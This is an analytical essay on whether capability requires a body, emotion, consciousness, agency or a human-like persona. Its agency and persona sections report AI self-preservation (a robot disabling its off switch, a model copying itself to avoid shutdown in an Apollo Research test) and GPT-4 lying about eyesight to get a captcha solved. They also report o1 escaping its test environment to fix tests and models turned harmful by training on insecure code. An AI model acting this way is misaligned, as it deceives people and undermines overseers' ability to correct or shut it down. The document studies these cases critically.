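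Brooks supported the hypothesis with the history of life. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates only 550 million years ago. Humans arrived 2.5 million years ago and have been writing for less than 5,000 years. Moving and sensing took nearly all of that time to evolve, so he inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly easy to add once a creature can move around and respond to its surroundings. He considered the objection that symbols might be the key invention, since progress was rapid once they appeared. He replied that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than his.

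The title of Rodney Brooks's paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess" comes from his reply to people who kept telling him what his robots could not do. He wrote that nobody should dismiss the intelligence of elephants because they don't play chess. This is a good argument against anthropocentric bias, but the same reasoning applies to a program that can prove theorems but cannot climb stairs.

Brooks said that his hypothesis would have to be tested against evidence, and it now looks wrong as a claim about all intelligence. Language models work through typed input and output, and they became fluent and learned advanced mathematics without first learning to move through the physical world. The evolutionary timetable shows how hard each step was for evolution, which, unlike language models, could not learn from human writing. Dreyfus doubted Brooks's approach for a different reason. He thought the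 robots were like ants, responding to a few fixed features of their surroundings and learning nothing. According to Dreyfus, Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks later planned with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, reached none of its goals and ended up in a museum.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Brooks cites, likewise held that mobility, sharp vision and the ability to survive in a changing environment are necessary for true intelligence. He is better known for Moravec's paradox. According to Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025), he and others noticed in the late 1980s that computers did well on intelligence tests but failed at things young children can do. The paradox fits poorly with the claim that physical skill has to come first, since the computers acquired the supposedly higher abilities without it.

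The usual explanation for Moravec's paradox is that people have evolved to handle objects so well that they do not notice how difficult it is, and so cannot explain to a machine how they do it. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, replies that nobody has tested the paradox empirically and that it mainly reflects which problems researchers find worth working on. Tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as looking up a name in a list, rarely appear among the examples. The paradox may describe some striking cases, but it is a poor basis for predicting which tasks will be hard for machines next.

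### Robots in early 2026

Dreyfus and Brooks would find the most support today in physical work. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed what robots could do without human control as of February 2026. They graded each task by the best robot available, whether or not it looked human.

| Task | State of the art |
|---|---|
| Picking and placing warehouse items of varying weight and fragility | In commercial use, with reliability above 99% |
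| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% accurate in an hour-long demonstration, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Inserting small objects such as keys and earphones | Possible in laboratories, typically three to five times slower than a person |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research: a robot positions planks while a person does the screwing |

Robots do best where a company can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with objects and places not seen in training. Robots need more of it in homes than in warehouses, because people buy new pans and move the furniture. Laundry folding and tidying were the household tasks closest to practical use, and robots had managed both in unfamiliar homes.

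Robots still had trouble with stairs and doors in March 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) quotes one roboticist who said that robots cannot handle them reliably and another who did not think the problem was "totally solved". Three months earlier, the robot company Physical Intelligence had shown a robot opening a self-closing door and going through it. Both reports can be right, since a robot that gets through one door on camera may fail at the next. Backflips look more impressive than climbing stairs or opening doors, but a robot can practise them on a flat floor where nothing unexpected happens.

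These failures are weak evidence that intelligence in general needs a body, because the tasks themselves, such as washing a pan, require one. Robots have always had bodies, yet they can do a much narrower range of things than chatbots. Much of the recent progress has also come in the opposite order from the one Brooks recommended. Several leading companies start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it to control a robot.

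How much the remaining gap matters for AGI depends on which cognitive tasks the definition includes. If it includes only tasks that a person could do at a computer, difficulty climbing stairs is irrelevant. AI has further to go if the definition also includes everything a plumber has to work out while reaching behind a sink.

### Borrowed experience

People who believe that intelligence needs a body can reasonably reply that language models succeed by drawing on human bodily experience. People with bodies wrote the training text, and they recorded what they had learned about hot stoves and heavy boxes. Macrine (2026) points out that before these models, only embodied beings that had to keep themselves alive could communicate fluently. A model trained on their writing could pick up their sense of what matters without needing one of its own.

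Much of what language models know probably depends on training data produced by people with bodies. But this claim is weaker than Dreyfus's original one, that the machine itself would need a model of a body like ours. It allows a system trained on that data to be intelligent without having a body.

If the weaker claim is right, AI systems that rely on borrowed knowledge should do worse at skills people have not written down, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, Physical Intelligence (2025) trained robots on household challenges proposed by an outsider, Benjie Holson, including using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. Most tasks took under nine hours of training examples. The company's own model, which had previously learned from a wide range of robot data, succeeded 52 per cent of the time and got 72 per cent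 of the way through the tasks on average. A standard model trained on images and text, without that robot experience, completed none of the tasks after further training and got 9 per cent of the way through them on average.

Physical Intelligence builds robot models, so it has an interest in showing that robot data matters, but its explanation is plausible. Few people post instructions for moving an arm across a greasy pan, because most people can already do it and would struggle to describe it. On this account, Moravec's paradox results mostly from a shortage of data, which more robots and practice could fix.

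### Emotion and the Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made the best-known scientific case that good decisions depend on emotion. It began with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. One of them, E.V.R., did well on laboratory tests of reasoning and memory but repeatedly made decisions that harmed him, and did not learn from them. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, introduced a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task, that reproduced the problem in a laboratory:

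1. The player receives $2,000 in play money and sits in front of four decks of cards. The aim is to make as much profit as possible.
2. The player turns over one card at a time and may switch decks whenever they like. Every card pays something.
3. Some cards also carry a penalty, which the player learns about only after turning the card.
4. The game stops after 100 cards, a number that the player does not know in advance.

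| Deck | Winnings per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250 in total, spread over five cards | $250 loss |
| B | $100 | $1,250 in total, in rarer and larger amounts | $250 loss |
| C | $50 | $250 in total, in frequent small amounts | $250 gain |
| D | $50 | $250 in total, in rarer and larger amounts | $250 gain |

The 44 healthy volunteers sampled all the decks, preferred A and B at first, and then moved towards C and D. E.V.R. and six patients with similar damage started in the same way but kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played as well as the healthy volunteers, so brain damage in general did not explain the difference. Healthy players improved with repetition, but E.V.R. did no better on three later attempts, the last of which came after six months.

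Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that experience attaches a bodily feeling, or the brain's representation of one, to the options a person is considering. A bad feeling steers the person away from an option and a good one encourages them to choose it, sometimes without the person noticing. On this account, the patients could imagine the consequences of choosing deck A, but no feeling marked them as bad.

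In a 1997 follow-up, Damasio's group measured how much players sweated just before each choice. Healthy players began to sweat more when about to pick from a bad deck, and began to prefer the good decks, before they could say which decks were good. The patients showed no such response, and several kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out which ones were bad.

### What the players knew

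The 1997 result suggested that players' bodily reactions reflected which decks were better before the players consciously knew. But the researchers had only asked players to say all they knew and felt about the game, and people often leave things out when they answer such open questions. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with 40 students. Half got the original questions. The other half got more specific ones, which asked them to rate every deck, estimate its average result and say which they would choose if they could keep only one.

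When asked the better questions, nearly all the students who were choosing well could name a good deck, and usually give figures that justified the choice. Their answers showed knowledge of the best strategy more reliably than their play did. Maia and McClelland concluded that an unconscious bodily signal was not needed to explain the healthy players' choices, but they did not rule one out, and they did not measure sweating.

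They also suggested that the patients might simply have had trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. The bad decks look best at the start, and one of them pays out on nine cards in a row before a loss of $1,250. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah had tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks lost their early advantage. On that version, patients with the same kind of brain damage did about as well as healthy people. This result is a more serious problem for Damasio's interpretation than the students' answers are, because the patients still had the damage that was supposed to deprive them of somatic markers.

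Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the hypothesis had never depended on what players consciously know. Its central claim is that knowledge does not reliably lead to good choices without an emotional signal, which fits the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them. They added that abandoning an old habit requires a stop signal, which may itself be a somatic marker. This could be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because if every signal that changes behaviour counts as emotional, then emotion is necessary by definition.

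The measurements of sweating provide modest support for this view. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of healthy players. Across the 15 that could be combined for this analysis, people who sweated more before choosing tended to play better, but the correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in play. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller still, and the published studies probably exaggerate it because journals tend to favour positive results.

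### Feeling or valuing

Even if Damasio is right about people, the gambling task shows only that a good player needs some way of keeping track of which decks are worth choosing, not that the player must feel anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave a version of the task to 120 people and five language models from 2024 and early 2025. They changed the wording and the payoffs in case the models had memorised the original. All five models chose the good decks more often than the people did.

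The two simple rules that Li and colleagues used as benchmarks both played near-optimally. One, called ε-greedy, mostly repeats whichever choice has paid best on average, much like the crude learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above Deep Blue. The other adds a bonus to the average payoff of any deck it has rarely tried, then picks the deck with the highest total. A defender of emotion could say that the models again drew on human writing, but neither rule learned from any, and neither has anything that resembles a body.

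The models also made decisions differently from people. In a second game, players bet on whether a coin lay under a red or a blue box, after seeing how many boxes there were of each colour. People staked little when the odds were close to even and much more when the odds were good. The models varied their stakes less. Two of them bet about 90 per cent of their points whatever the odds and got the highest scores. Another model, Gemini, placed low bets and did worse than the people. Human caution was not the best strategy in this game, but it may be sensible when a loss means missing the rent.

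This kind of decision therefore seems to require values but not feelings. In the gambling task, the experimenters had already chosen play money as the measure of success. Outside a laboratory, people have to decide for themselves whether money matters more than a friendship, and emotion plausibly plays a large part in that choice. A machine could instead get its values from its designers or its training. Emotion also does not always improve human decisions. In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues acknowledged that patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people on some tasks.

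### Consciousness, life and understanding

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. People tend to assume the two go together, since humans have both. Seth calls today's AI systems "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways" and expects them to become more so. He treats whether they are or could be conscious as a separate question, and thinks consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation.

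If Seth is right, getting better at mathematics does not bring a model closer to having experiences, because it does not make the model any more alive. His view therefore counts against the idea that intelligence needs consciousness, since it leads us to expect very intelligent machines that feel nothing. Seth mentions two people who disagree with him about machines, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks conscious AI already exists, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks it may be possible before long. But someone can believe that a chatbot is conscious without believing that it has to be conscious to work.

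The philosopher John Searle came closer to making consciousness a requirement. In 1980 he described a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. His answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, yet he understands nothing in the exchange. Searle argued that a computer, like the man, follows rules about symbols without knowing what they mean, so running the right program is not enough for understanding.

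Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms, an approach close to Brooks's. Searle thought this would only give the man more symbols to process, some of them from a camera. He believed that understanding depends on the biological powers of the brain, and later argued that a state can have real meaning for a creature only if it could in principle become conscious.

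The first reply is stronger than Searle allowed. A man who had memorised rules good enough to discuss any subject in Chinese would be doing an enormous amount of processing that he could not follow, and his sense that he did not understand might be a poor guide to what that processing amounted to. But the reply shows at most that the system could understand, not that it does.

No AI system could refute Searle by performing well, because his example assumes perfect performance. He could have accepted every line of the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, and still denied that Claude understood any of it. Dreyfus and Brooks, by contrast, named things that machines without bodies would be unable to do, and they were partly wrong. Intelligence may well require consciousness if the word means real understanding in Searle's sense, but if it means capability,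 the man in the room has as much of it as a native speaker.

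## The view that high capability brings agency with it

Agency is the human-like trait that is hardest to separate from capability. Some researchers want to build very capable machines that answer questions or finish set tasks without pursuing goals of their own, much as the man in Searle's Chinese room answers what he is given and never starts anything himself. Others doubt that such machines could match agents in capability.

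### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected advanced AI to pursue goals and wanted to make sure those goals were safe. Karnofsky argued that it had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called tool AI.

His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and traffic and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick the user, because it isn't trying to get them to take a particular route.

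According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the calculation, including the action's likely effects and the main alternatives. He thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, so they could leave out the instruction to act. A tool that needed more data could report what to collect and why. He expected AGI to work as a tool by default.

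Keeping a very capable AI as a tool may be difficult because its best advice could be to let it act on its own. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan uses all of its owner's resources, including the AI itself. If asked how to make a company profitable, a very capable tool might recommend putting itself in charge. The owner could refuse, but would be rejecting what looked like the best available plan.

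### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence usually treat the AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking instead about comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop.

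Some services would develop new ones. If no service could predict how a bridge will age, others could gather the data, then train and test one that could. Together, the services could eventually do almost anything people asked and speed up AI research, without any of them having a long-term goal. Drexler accepted that people might build agents as one product among many, but denied that progress depended on them.

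The division into specialised services looks less natural now that a single language model can translate, write software and help prove theorems. But a general model need not be much of an agent. A company can have one translate a contract and use only the translation, which is close to the kind of service Drexler described.

### The Scientist AI

The most detailed design for capability without agency comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind today's AI, and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals for how they turn out. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio now leads the research, treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome,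 for example, may be highly intelligent but has almost no affordances. LawZero plans to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how it would work:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. A blog post saying that a pill cures baldness becomes a record that a certain blog made this claim on a certain date. Only such things as direct measurements and proven statements go in as facts.
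2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given those records. It has to account for the blogger's claim, and the best explanation may be that the blogger sells the pill.
3. Training rewards only a good fit to the fixed data. What happens after somebody acts on a prediction never feeds back into training, so the Predictor gets no practice at influencing people.
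4. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides whether to release each answer. It withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

An ordinary language model may pick up the drives that people express in its training text. The Scientist AI would instead treat a plea for survival as evidence about whoever wrote it. It could still be useful, for example by identifying the most informative experiment for a researcher to run or by checking an AI agent's proposed actions.

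So far this is mostly theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Serious harm would require many answers to understate the danger in a coordinated way, and nothing in training rewards that coordination. However, they list requirements for rewriting the data but give no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes experiments to test the assumptions. The organisation's research page lists papers but no released system, so nobody knows whether a Scientist AI would be as capable as a model trained in the usual way.

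Predictions can also change what they predict. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may keep the other's supporters at home. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen in an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no influence. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. That inability would matter more as more people relied on the system, because the imagined world would then differ more from the real one.

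Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that somebody could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and telling it the results. If so, a system with very little agency can have most of an agent's capability, but anyone who has built it could turn it into an agent with little extra work.

### Gwern's reply

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, is the best-known reply to Karnofsky. Gwern argues that agents would both perform and learn better than tools.

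The argument about use is that commercial pressure favors systems that act on their own. People use directions to reach a destination, and they would prefer not to drive there themselves. Keeping a person in charge of each action also slows the system down. Suppose a human check takes up half the time of every decision a trading program makes. Even if the program became infinitely fast, the program and the person checking it would be only twice as fast as before, so a rival without the human check would win.

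A person working with an AI may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

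Gwern argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that analyses results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would require. An AI can similarly gain by choosing which examples to study, how long to work on a problem or when to look something up. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, in a passage that Karnofsky quoted and found vague. Gwern's examples make that argument much more concrete.

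Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof holds if the agent has learned when acting doesn't help, but, as Gwern recognises, the two could still be equally good.

The larger problem is that Gwern defines actions too broadly. The list includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. By that standard, a language model acts even when it answers a single question and has no goal that lasts beyond the answer. Good learners may well have to make such choices, but a system can make them without pursuing any goal in the outside world. The commercial argument is more convincing, and it would hold even if tools were as intelligent as agents.

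### A reason to stay switched on

A separate argument, known as instrumental convergence, holds that capable agents with very different goals would have reason to stay in existence and acquire resources, because each would help with almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in the 2012 paper that also contains the orthogonality thesis.

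The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed it up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Imagine a robot whose only goal is to get a cup of coffee onto a desk. It succeeds 95 per cent of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It could disable its off switch first, at the cost of a small delay that lowers its chance of success to 94 per cent. These invented numbers give the following chances that the coffee arrives:

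| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody may switch the robot off | 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% | 94% |
| Somebody may switch it off, but an equally good robot would take over | 95% | 94% |
| Nobody will switch it off | 95% | 94% |

The robot disables the switch only in the first case. Its calculation includes only the chance that the coffee will arrive, with no fear of death or value placed on existing. When another robot can take over, it leaves the switch alone because the coffee will arrive anyway. An animal with a survival instinct would protect itself even if another could take its place.

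The result depends on the robot having a goal, knowing about the switch and being able to reach it. Karnofsky noticed that Omohundro defines an AI as having "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Instrumental convergence is a claim about what a capable agent would probably do. Because it assumes an agent, it can't establish that capability brings agency.

### Whether the argument projects human drives onto machines

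The science writer Amanda Gefter thinks stories about AI wanting to survive reveal more about people than about machines. For her April 2026 Quanta Magazine article, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, she went back to the transcripts behind two of these stories.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on television that OpenAI's GPT-4 had hired a person to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, and had claimed to have poor eyesight. According to the transcripts, researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it an account on a hiring site, a false name and a credit card. The model came up with only the excuse about eyesight. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still credits the model with thinking up a way to get a human to solve the puzzle, but Gefter's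 account undercuts that example.

The other story came from Geoffrey Hinton, who told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server. Gefter compared this with a transcript from the testing group Apollo Research. The researchers had told the model that it should promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email saying that the company had abandoned that aim and would therefore shut the model down, and explaining how the model might copy itself. Hinton told Gefter that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4. He added that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set subgoals would realise that it had to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

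The transcript is evidence against Hinton's further remark that these systems "want to survive like we do", but it fits his point about subgoals quite well. The researchers gave the system a goal about energy, not survival, and copying itself served that goal. The transcript provides little evidence about ordinary use, because the instructions ruled out every competing consideration and the email came close to suggesting the plan.

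Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Gefter interviewed, also rejects the reasoning behind the subgoals, arguing that a person asked to fetch coffee doesn't first try to accumulate the world's resources. This is a fair objection to predictions that a machine would take extreme measures for a trivial goal. It is less effective against the example of the coffee robot, which takes one easy precaution. People take easy precautions too, such as looking before they cross the road, and they stop there partly because they care about many things besides the task.

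The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objects on different grounds. A living cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it falls apart, so some things are good for it and others bad. He thinks an AI would care about surviving only if it had a similarly precarious body, though not necessarily a human-shaped one. Nothing a chatbot writes affects whether it holds together. Di Paolo imagines a robot that overheats when it works and loses its skills when it doesn't, so it might respond to a request by suggesting that the job wait until tomorrow.

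He may be right about caring, but the coffee robot disables the switch without caring about survival in his sense. Insisting that a machine must resemble an organism before it can have a reason to avoid shutdown would be similar to anthropocentric bias, with living things as the standard instead of people.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry offers a better objection in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress. He grants that the argument requires no emotion, but thinks it relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". A chess program tries to win, but it doesn't resist being unplugged just before checkmate, because its goal is confined to the game. Evolved creatures have goals that persist from one situation to the next. Designers could give an AI goals that apply only while it is running and always yield to new instructions.

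A robot with such goals would leave its switch alone, but it is hard to make sure that a trained system has them, because developers do not program a language model's goals directly. Bengio and colleagues describe how a system can behave well in every test because its learned goal happens to match the intended one in those tests, and then diverge from the intended goal in use. Boudry also suggests reducing the machine's reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as resistance, including whether persuading the owner to delay the shutdown does.

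A machine can also acquire human-like drives from its training data. Bengio and colleagues expect models that imitate human writing to imitate human drives as well, including self-preservation. Boudry calls such behaviour role-play, but he still considers it reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to a bank account. If these drives come from the data rather than from high capability, a system trained in another way might never have them.

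### Degrees of agency

Agency is not simply present or absent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel divide it into four dimensions, each with its own gradations. Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction, and efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings. Goal complexity covers how elaborate its goals are, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Familiar systems come out very differently:

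| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Runs unattended | Warms a building | One fixed target | One task |
| AlphaGo Zero | Chooses every move | Changes only the board | One goal, with long plans | One game |
| Chatbot answering questions | Waits for each question | Depends on what readers do | Set by the question | Very wide |
| Coding agent | Works for long stretches alone | Edits files and runs programs | Many nested subgoals | Wide, mostly on computers |

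Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, define agents using five dimensions, including the ability to learn and to stay consistent over time. They also found that companies selling agents define them differently. OpenAI emphasizes finishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic emphasizes the model directing its own process and use of tools.

Organisms with little intelligence can still have robust agency. Ali Hossaini, of King's College London, points to bacteria and slime moulds, which maintain themselves and pursue food without anything like thought. But capability probably brings some dimensions of agency with it. A system that can finish a month-long project has to manage complex goals, almost by definition. It does not need much autonomy, since it could stop for approval at every step. Its owner can also limit its efficacy by restricting what it can access.

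### What the spread of agents is evidence of

Karnofsky forecast that AI would come as tools by default. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* singles out this forecast as unusually concrete. It held up well for the first chatbots, which could discuss almost any subject but did very little unless asked. In 2025 and 2026, however, the leading companies put much of their effort into agents that use software and carry out long tasks.

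Commercial demand is enough to explain why AI systems are becoming more agentic. *If Anyone Builds It* says that companies are building them this way because users want it. But customers seem to want finished work more than independence. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which users hesitated to give an agent instructions because they were unsure how far it would go.

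The way developers build agents also suggests that much of their capability does not depend on acting. A typical agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly, passing it the results of each step. The same model can answer single questions in a chat window, using the same knowledge of medicine or programming. The repeated calls let it complete work that consists of acting, such as finding a fault in a large program, fixing it and testing the repair. A person could carry out the same steps on the model's advice, but much more slowly, as in Gwern's trading example.

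However, the chat version may have gained some of its ability from being trained to pursue goals. If Anyone Builds It argues that AI tends to become more driven as developers train it to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Bengio and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for reaching goals, as a standard way to teach AI new tasks. If this training also makes a model better at answering hard questions, it increases capability and agency together, and switching off the model's tools does not undo it.

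A fair comparison would involve training two systems with the same data and computing power, rewarding one for completing tasks and building the other as a Scientist AI. Both would then answer questions that require no action, such as predicting the result of a drug trial. If the Scientist AI did as well, agency would seem to be an optional feature that customers pay for. If it did much worse, that would support Gwern's argument about learning, which now lacks such evidence. Nobody can run this comparison yet because no Scientist AI exists, and the companies with the most computing power are focused on selling agents.

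## The view that human terms describe today's AI systems best

Human terms could still make sense for describing today's language models even if Bostrom is right that most possible minds are nothing like ours. The models learned from human writing, and developers then trained them to converse like a helpful person, which may be enough to make their behaviour resemble ours. Some people who hold this view mean only that a word such as "wants" helps to predict what a model will do, while others think the model may also feel something.

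### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who planned the robot Cog with Brooks, gave the best-known account of when it is reasonable to say that a machine wants something. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, for example to work out where a dropped stone will land. The design stance relies on what the thing is for, so an alarm clock set for seven should ring at seven, however it works inside. The intentional stance means treating the thing as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what is rational given them.

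Dennett often used the example of a chess computer. Nobody can predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, but a good player who assumes it wants to win can often guess the move. The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes the same point about the chess program Stockfish in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026). "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers", though both are true. The intentional stance is less useful for a thermostat, because anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict everything it will do.

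Dennett thought that a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance, which treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail. He thought there was no deeper fact about belief. Searle disagreed, since the man in his Chinese room would pass that test without understanding Chinese.

The Stockfish example also shows that taking the stance requires assuming only that a thing is rational. A paperclip-making machine could be rational without resembling a person in any other way. If saying that a system "wants" things predicts its behaviour well, that is evidence that the system is goal-directed, but more evidence is needed to show that it pursues its goals as a person would.

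### Characters and role play

Someone taking the intentional stance can always describe the chess engine Stockfish as wanting to win. But a language model can write as a pirate in one conversation and as a tax adviser in the next, so it is unclear whose wants to describe. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that human terms apply to the character a model is playing, and only in the way they apply to a character in a play.

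They illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot can play this role and eventually reveal that the object was, say, a mouse. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who did this would be cheating, because they were supposed to choose an object at the start. The chatbot may never have chosen an object and may only have kept its answers consistent with each other.

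Shanahan and colleagues thought role play could cause harm. A chatbot playing a character that fears being switched off could act as that character would, and any harm to people would be the same even if the chatbot was only playing a part. Ibrahim and Cheng are generally critical of human terms, but they recommend the role-play metaphor because it directs attention to the training data and to the context in which a model produced a reply.

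Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, have since developed the idea into an account of how training produces the character. *The Persona Selection Model* proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text. Later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which becomes the model's persona, or the character it presents. On this account, a person using a chatbot is dealing with something like a character in a story the model is writing, and the paper compares the model itself to an actor or an author.

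This would explain some odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes Claude once promising to bring employees snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Nobody would train an assistant to say this, but in human writing, someone who promises to bring snacks usually has a body and wears clothes.

Training a model in one narrow area can change its behavior in others. Researchers found that training a model on insecure computer code could make it respond harmfully to unrelated questions. According to *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), the effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for harmful code.

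This difference makes sense in human terms. If a client asks for a login page and the contractor secretly leaves a security hole in it, the client should expect trouble from that contractor elsewhere. If a teacher asks for the same faulty page to show students what a security hole looks like, the contractor who builds it has done nothing wrong. The code is identical, but it suggests a different sort of person. A less human explanation accounts for part of the result, because a model that already follows instructions has little to learn from more examples of following them. But it doesn't explain why training on secretly faulty code should lead to bad behaviour on subjects unrelated to programming.

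Envisioning's *Persona selection model* describes the account as a working hypothesis. Marks and colleagues leave open how completely it explains a model's behaviour, and whether it will still hold as developers use more training after the text-prediction stage. That training may reward a model mainly for completing tasks, which could give the model habits that don't belong to any character in the text it first learned to predict.

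### Stories as training data

If a model draws its character from what it has read, its developers should be able to improve the character by giving it better reading. Marks and colleagues recommended adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported results from related experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained older Claude models on various kinds of material and measured how often the models misbehaved in a test made of fictional dilemmas:

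- Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.
- Training on stories in which AIs behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.
- Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but did not improve the results of separate audits.

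The last result makes the others more informative. A model could learn to recognise one kind of test question and give the approved answer, but that would not easily explain why a story about another AI, or practice in advising a worried person, would change what the model does when it faces a dilemma itself. The persona account's explanation is that the stories and the advice both changed the kind of character the model presents. The account also gives developers some reason to worry about the many stories in which AIs turn on their makers.

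But the effect has limits. Jack Lindsey, one of the three researchers behind the persona account, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. People are inconsistent too, but we generally expect someone who is honest about one subject to be honest about others. If a model is honest only in some contexts, describing it as having an honest character will sometimes lead to bad predictions.

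### Representations of emotion

Researchers can also look inside a model for evidence of human-like traits. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* explains that a language model turns the text it receives into many intermediate numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute its output. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns that represent emotion concepts in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, as they report in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

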